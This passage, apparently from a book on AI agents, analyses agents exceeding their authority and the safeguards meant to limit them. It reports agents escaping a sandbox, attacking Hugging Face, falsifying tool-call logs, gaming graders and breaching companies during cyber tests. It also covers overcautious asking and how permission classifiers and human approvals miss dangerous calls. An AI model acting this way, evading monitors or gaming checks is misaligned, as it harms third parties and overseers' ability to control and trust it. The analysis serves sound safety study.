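The case gets harder if the user has written "use whatever access you can find". OpenAI's model would have to work out whether a higher-ranking rule overrides the user's instruction. Claude would have to weigh the instruction against the colleague's interests and consider whether the user has any right to lend out the account. Both should probably ask before using it. A careless model could mistake the broad wording for permission or wrongly conclude that the colleague wouldn't mind.

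The agent that deleted PocketOS's database faced nearly the same choice when it found an access token in an unrelated file. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents faced it too in July 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. Each agent was told to use only the specified flaw, so its authority covered one target program. It was also told that any other route would fail.

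According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software. They used it to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet through a previously unknown flaw. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed by accident. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. By then, agents had also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

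*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most 3.5 percent of them joined. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined.

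About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.

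### What the agents' reasoning showed

METR found in August 2026 that many agents had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack went beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI was just completing a task and hadn't known it was hacking. METR's findings contradict the second claim.

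The attack was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task. They didn't just submit one, because they expected a grader to also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flags would have earned full marks.

The agents were trying to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the grader worked. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions, while METR considers the grader the main motive. The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because most of the agents were seeking both.

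A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one vetoed it as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

That last agent stopped to ask, but it asked other agents, which had no authority to approve anything. METR found no agent that told a human about the misconduct, and only three to six that considered it. One agent treated the lack of objections on the message board as permission to find out what some stolen credentials gave access to. Twenty-five of the 100 agents had joined in at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because the agents were dividing it up. Obeying such an assignment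 amounts to following a prompt injection, though no outside attacker was involved here.

METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators could not run the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI covered one short period and seven questions, none of them about how training had produced the behaviour. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 long transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

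In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls, so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Still, comparing a model's claims with the harness's record is a weaker check if the model can alter the record.

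### Three organisations that Claude broke into

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, across three incidents, led to unauthorised access to an organisation's live systems.

Anthropic had asked the models to break into another machine on a network that was meant to be simulated and find a hidden flag. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a configuration error connected the test to the real internet, and the models broke into real companies. PBS reports that they used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that two of the organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

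Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. It reports that all three wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Anthropic says the models had their normal safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring against misuse.

These models did roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong machines. The mistake is easier to excuse than the attack on Hugging Face, because the testers had told the models that the scenario was fictional. But Anthropic warns Claude in its rules not to conclude too readily that a situation isn't real, and a model that breaks into other computers has good reason to check whether it is. We can't calculate a rate of disobedience from the six runs, because the review doesn't show in how many of the 141,006 runs a model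 had a similar opportunity and didn't take it.

### The British institute's tests

From 25 to 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while attempting two cybersecurity challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts don't show which was more likely to act without permission.

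According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw signs of possible deception and hadn't expected behaviour this severe.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The incident therefore didn't require a fault in the agents' isolation. Out-Law reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including that it had never told the agents explicitly what they must not do on the internet.

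In September AISI reported results from a full simulation that put no real systems at risk. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. These figures count completed attacks, so part of the difference may be that Astra succeeds more often when it tries, rather than that it is more willing to exceed its scope.

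### Four explanations

Investigators and commentators have offered several explanations for overreach, and each leads one to expect different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded finishing the task | overreach mainly where the permitted route fails, more of it as training goes on, and attempts to fool the grader |
| The scope was unclear | agents that think the action is allowed, and less overreach with clearer instructions |
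| The isolation was faulty | agents that do what the testers asked, but to real systems |
| The model had aims of its own | overreach even on easy or finished tasks, and attempts to hide it from people |

The evidence on the attack on Hugging Face best fits the explanation based on rewards. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents also became more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

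OpenAI then searched its training records and found the same pattern on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but its interface had no way to set the time. It took administrator control of the computer, used it to change the time, and received a reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model.

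The GRPO formula from the section on training shows why a broken task can have such a strong effect. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task eight times, and one attempt earns the reward by cheating. The other seven earn nothing, even if they truthfully report that the task can't be done. The cheating attempt then gets an advantage of 2.65. If seven of eight attempts at an ordinary task succeed, six honestly and one by cheating, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of only 0.38. The update in favour of cheating is therefore seven times as strong on the impossible task.

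Unclear scope explains less about the Hugging Face case, because many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. Instructions still seem to matter. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from its products could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed both together, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from the instructions. A prompt may also work by making the model give more weight to a boundary it already knew about. In AISI's July tests, by contrast, missing instructions may have been an important cause.

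Faulty isolation can let an agent reach a real system, but it usually doesn't explain why the agent tries to. The three incidents at Anthropic are the exception, because the same break-ins would have been the right behaviour inside the simulation. By contrast, OpenAI's agents had to get out of their environment before they could attack anyone. In AISI's simulation, the models attacked targets outside their scope even though the isolation held.

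The explanation that models act on their own aims has the least direct support. METR found that the agents tried to falsify records to fool the automated grader, and that the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. OpenAI reports the same. The agents did sometimes deceive Hugging Face, for example by giving malicious files harmless descriptions, but they did so to further the attack.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, because the results could help other agents. A simple desire for reward doesn't explain this, since a model interested only in its own score would have let others take the risk, and METR noticed no such free-riding. OpenAI thinks this cooperation began with training in which agents worked together through an official tool, and then spread to situations where nobody had asked for it. If so, training had produced a general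 tendency to help other agents that led models well outside their assigned tasks.

It is hard to say when such a tendency amounts to an aim. A useful test would be to check whether the agents still help each other when their tasks are easy, or when helping means harming someone. METR's agreement excluded whether these agents would have done worse under other conditions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

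### Asking too often

An agent that never acts without permission would have avoided all these incidents, but it would be of little use. Anthropic tells Claude that excessive caution is as real a risk as doing harm. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for alternatives to waiting, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making a choice that is easy to reverse. If an agent starts a ten-hour job at night and stops after an hour to ask which date format to use, its user loses nine hours over something the agent could have changed later.

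In the office tests described earlier, requiring models to ask for confirmation prevented more than half of the unauthorised changes but left more tasks unfinished. It left roughly one to four more tasks unfinished for each run in which it prevented an unauthorised change, assuming the three models in that experiment would otherwise have made such changes as often as the models in the main tests.

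By this estimate, asking for confirmation is worthwhile if an average unauthorised change does more than about four times as much harm as a finished task does good. By the earlier estimate for the same tests, delegation stops being worthwhile at about ten times. Between those two ratios, it is best to delegate the task and require confirmation. Below a ratio of about one, requiring confirmation does more harm than good.

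These averages cover very different calls. Asking permission helps mostly at the few steps that could do serious damage, but most of the delay comes from asking about harmless ones. A model that asked only before paying, deleting or using newly found credentials could keep much of the benefit and lose far fewer finished tasks. It would have to recognise those steps reliably and then stop to ask. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised such steps but usually went ahead.

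## How can outside limits be set on what a model's calls can do?

To delete a file or make a payment, a language model has to write a request, which ordinary software then runs or rejects. The harness, the operating system beneath it, and the service that receives the call can each block the request, regardless of the model's reasoning.

The hard part of limiting a call is working out what it will do. A harness can easily check a call to a payment tool, because the amount and the recipient are separate fields. A shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program, is much harder to check. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Filters that looked only at the wording of commands contributed to 52 of the reported cases. For example, a rule against "rm", the usual command for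 deleting a file, does not stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

### Permissions for one task

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. The agent that needed last month's sales figures could have a login that only lets it read one table of the sales database. If that login expired after an hour, a copy left in an old settings file would soon be useless.

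Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for programming agents that run on Anthropic's servers. The agent holds a substitute for the user's GitHub credential, never the real one. The substitute works only with a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the agreed branch (a separate line of work within the project), and then attaches the real credential.

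These limits don't prevent mistakes within what the agent is allowed to do. The agent can still send bad code to the agreed branch, and an agent that may issue refunds can refund the wrong customer. An expiry time also does little against a fast mistake, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds.

It is also hard to know in advance which permissions a task needs. For *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a language model each listed the permissions needed for each of 60 office tasks. They disagreed about at least one permission in 20 of the tasks. A review found that the person was wrong in 10 of these cases and the model in 8, and left 2 undecided. If the list of permissions is too short, the agent can't do its work, and users may respond by removing the limit. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a user switched off delete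 protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

### Isolated machines

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files a program can reach and which computers it can contact. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses operating system features for this, so the limits also cover any program the agent's commands start. Anthropic says a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because a hijacked agent could send out the user's keys if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and then reach the network if the files were.

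A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any permitted network connection can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage it. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42 percent involved harm outside the project folder, so file limits around that folder wouldn't have prevented the rest.

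Most sandboxes also need exceptions, for instance to let the agent install software. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July through an internal service meant for installing software.

### Preview, undo and backups

The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old files before rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a settings file in the project, so it might remove temporary files or the entire source code. Their system, Caper, therefore runs each command before deciding whether to allow it:

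1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated machine.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of the files changed, the protected files read and the connections attempted.
4. A language model compares the report with what the user asked for.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

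To test Caper, Wu and colleagues made 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the program behind the command secretly destroyed a file. With no approval step, 71.6 percent of these dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the reviewing model could read the whole conversation without a report of the effects, harm fell to 17.6 percent, but the model also blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks. With the report, harm was 7.8 percent and the model blocked only 1.0 percent of the harmless tasks.

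The gain was smaller on 682 tasks from another benchmark with more varied dangers. The harm rate fell from 19.7 to 6.7 percent, but the share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4 to 48.6 percent.

A preview can miss damage that a program delays, or that it withholds when it detects a sandbox. Neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this. Some calls, such as sending an email, have no useful preview because their effect on the recipient can't be tested and then undone.

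A file system can also let an agent's changes be undone after they are made. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps the changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Agents did less well in Caper's paired tasks, where 35.3 percent of the dangerous runs under YoloFS ended in harm, nearly always because the agent had undone nothing. That figure probably understates the protection YoloFS gives, because it also relies on a person to review the changes at the end.

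Undoing an action can't recover a secret that has left the machine. Of the reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40 percent described a loss that was at least partly permanent. People are more likely to publish a disaster than a quick repair, so the share among all mistakes is probably lower. Backups help only if the agent's credentials don't give access to them. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the database and its backups.

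### Spending caps and logs

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose, even through a mistake nobody predicted. If an agent can spend at most €200 a day and somebody checks the account every Monday, it can lose at most €1,400 before anyone looks. The cap has to apply to total spending, because an agent could get round a limit on single payments by making several smaller ones. A cap doesn't limit other kinds of loss, such as a deleted file or a leaked contract.

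People need a log of calls to find damage and work out who was responsible, though a log doesn't directly prevent damage. A useful entry includes the person who set the task, the agent, the credential, the exact call, the result and anyone who approved it. If ten agents share one login, the service's records show only the login. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that OpenAI keeps such logs for its programming agent, Codex. The harness should write the log somewhere the agent can't change it, since some of the agents in July falsified records of their own calls.

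### Approval by habit

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of requests for single actions, which is better evidence of how carefully people review requests.

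In a more direct test, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time overall. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference, though testers who clicked without reading may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

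These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people probably guard their own files more carefully. Anthropic also commissioned the study while it was preparing to replace the requests with an automatic check. Even so, the testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, and ordinary users would have to catch several times as large a share for their review to be much of a safeguard.

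Even attentive users can't always tell what they're approving. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of their 290 reports and automatic approval to 80, with some overlap. Some users turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

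A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users grant more freedom.

### Automatic reviewers

Letting an agent work freely inside a sandbox, and requiring it to ask permission only when it needs to go outside, reduces how often it has to ask. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its own use.

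A second model can decide most of the remaining approval requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person 3 times instead of 720.

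Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It allows read-only actions and edits inside the project, and sends the rest to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each one. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real calls by the company's employees, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked calls from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But it also let through more "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help by doing something the user hadn't authorised. The share it missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

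Anthropic measured those misses on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, giving Claude Code 128 requests with a vague target or scope, such as cleaning up old branches. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode failed to block 81.0 percent of the unauthorised actions that followed. More than a third of all the actions in the test were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

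| Reviewer | Dangerous calls in the test | Missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% | no figure |
| Auto mode | the same commands | 11.0% | no figure |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | unauthorised actions after vague requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

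The classifier seems good at recognising dangerous commands but much worse at judging whether the user asked for them. Anthropic found the same when it examined the misses among the 52 actions. In most, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, the classifier counted that as consent to overwrite the project's history.

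Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version, which Anthropic has since strengthened. In tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for failures in AI systems, the changes lowered the share of deliberate attacks that were missed from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits the evidence on fatigue, because a person who gets three requests a day can read them more carefully than one who gets three hundred.

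### Two hundred calls again

In the earlier example, each of 200 acting calls had a 0.5 percent chance of doing damage, and the chance of at least some damage was about 63 percent. If a check misses a share *m* of the harmful calls, the chance becomes

P = 1 − (1 − 0.005 · m)²⁰⁰

A check that stops 90 percent of harmful calls has *m* = 0.1, which lowers the chance of some damage to about 10 percent. Auto mode missed 17 percent of real overeager actions, and at that rate the chance would be about 16 percent. At the 81 percent miss rate from Ji and colleagues' test, it would be 56 percent, only slightly lower than with no check.

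The formula assumes that each harmful call has the same chance of getting past the check. Suppose instead that the check always catches nine of ten equally common kinds of mistake and always misses the tenth. It still stops 90 percent of harmful calls on average, but in a run where every mistake is of the tenth kind, it stops none, and the chance of damage stays at 63 percent. An agent that works through a long list of vague clean-up requests could easily produce such a run.

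Shared blind spots also limit the benefit of a second check. If two checks each miss 10 percent of harmful calls and their misses are independent, together they would miss 1 percent, and the chance of damage over 200 calls would fall to about 1 percent. If both miss the same calls, together they would still miss 10 percent.

Anthropic's experiment hints that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they stopped only 6. Combining limits that work in different ways is therefore better. For example, a login that can't delete anything and a 48-hour delay on deletions don't depend on anyone's judgement of what the user meant.

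### How strict the limits should be

Stricter limits block more legitimate work. The security system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 ordinary development actions at its default setting, but 18 at its strictest.

The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what happens next. If the agent gets a reason and finds another way to proceed, as OpenAI's agents did after more than half of the refusals, the user loses a few seconds. If the agent stops and waits overnight for an answer, the user loses a night's work. If refusals are frequent enough, users turn the protection off, which leaves them worse off than a looser setting would have.

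Strict limits, like requests for permission, are mainly useful for the few calls that could do serious damage. Edits inside a project with good backups need little checking, while payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders are usually few enough for a person to read each request.

### Reading what the agent writes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents built on language models should be easier to oversee than other kinds of AI. Such an agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences that guide what it does. People can set a goal by writing it down and can read a plan before the agent carries it out. A network trained only by reward stores what it has learned in its weights, which people can't read directly.

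Tool calls support part of this argument, because the harness must be able to parse a call, so a person can usually read it too. The agents' written reasoning was also METR's main evidence that many of them knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope.

But a readable call doesn't always show what it will do. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked for a database update with the command "make migrate". Auto mode allowed the command, and a hidden step deleted three tables.

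Written reasoning is even less dependable, because it may not show what caused the action, as with the claim by Replit's agent that it had panicked. Training can also give a model tendencies that aren't in its written goals. The agents in July had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and someone who read only those instructions would not have predicted the attack.

An agent's explanations can also mislead an overseer into approving an action, so Anthropic removes them from the text that auto mode's classifier reads. When the company tried including both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

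OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The advantage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe can therefore shrink as models change, even if the models still write in English.

There is still a good case for monitoring a model's reasoning alongside its actions, because the reasoning might contain the only warning when a model strategically hides its intent. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer does not protect against such a model, which could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

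### Who answers for a delegated action

In the decided cases, courts have held the people and companies behind the software responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

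In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades that software had made without any person deciding to make them. After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known. That approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which might accept a price that neither its developer nor its user had foreseen.

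Neither case settles how the companies behind an agent should divide a loss. At PocketOS, the founder created the token, Cursor's harness ran the call, Anthropic trained the model, and Railway's service carried out the deletion immediately. Each could have made the loss less likely. Contracts will often decide who pays, and a log that names the person behind each call can at least show what happened.

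Approval requests complicate this, because they record that a particular person agreed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved more than 86 percent of the dangerous commands, so a recorded approval may not reflect real agreement. If the person who clicks "approve" has to bear the loss, the company that designed the request has less reason to make it informative.
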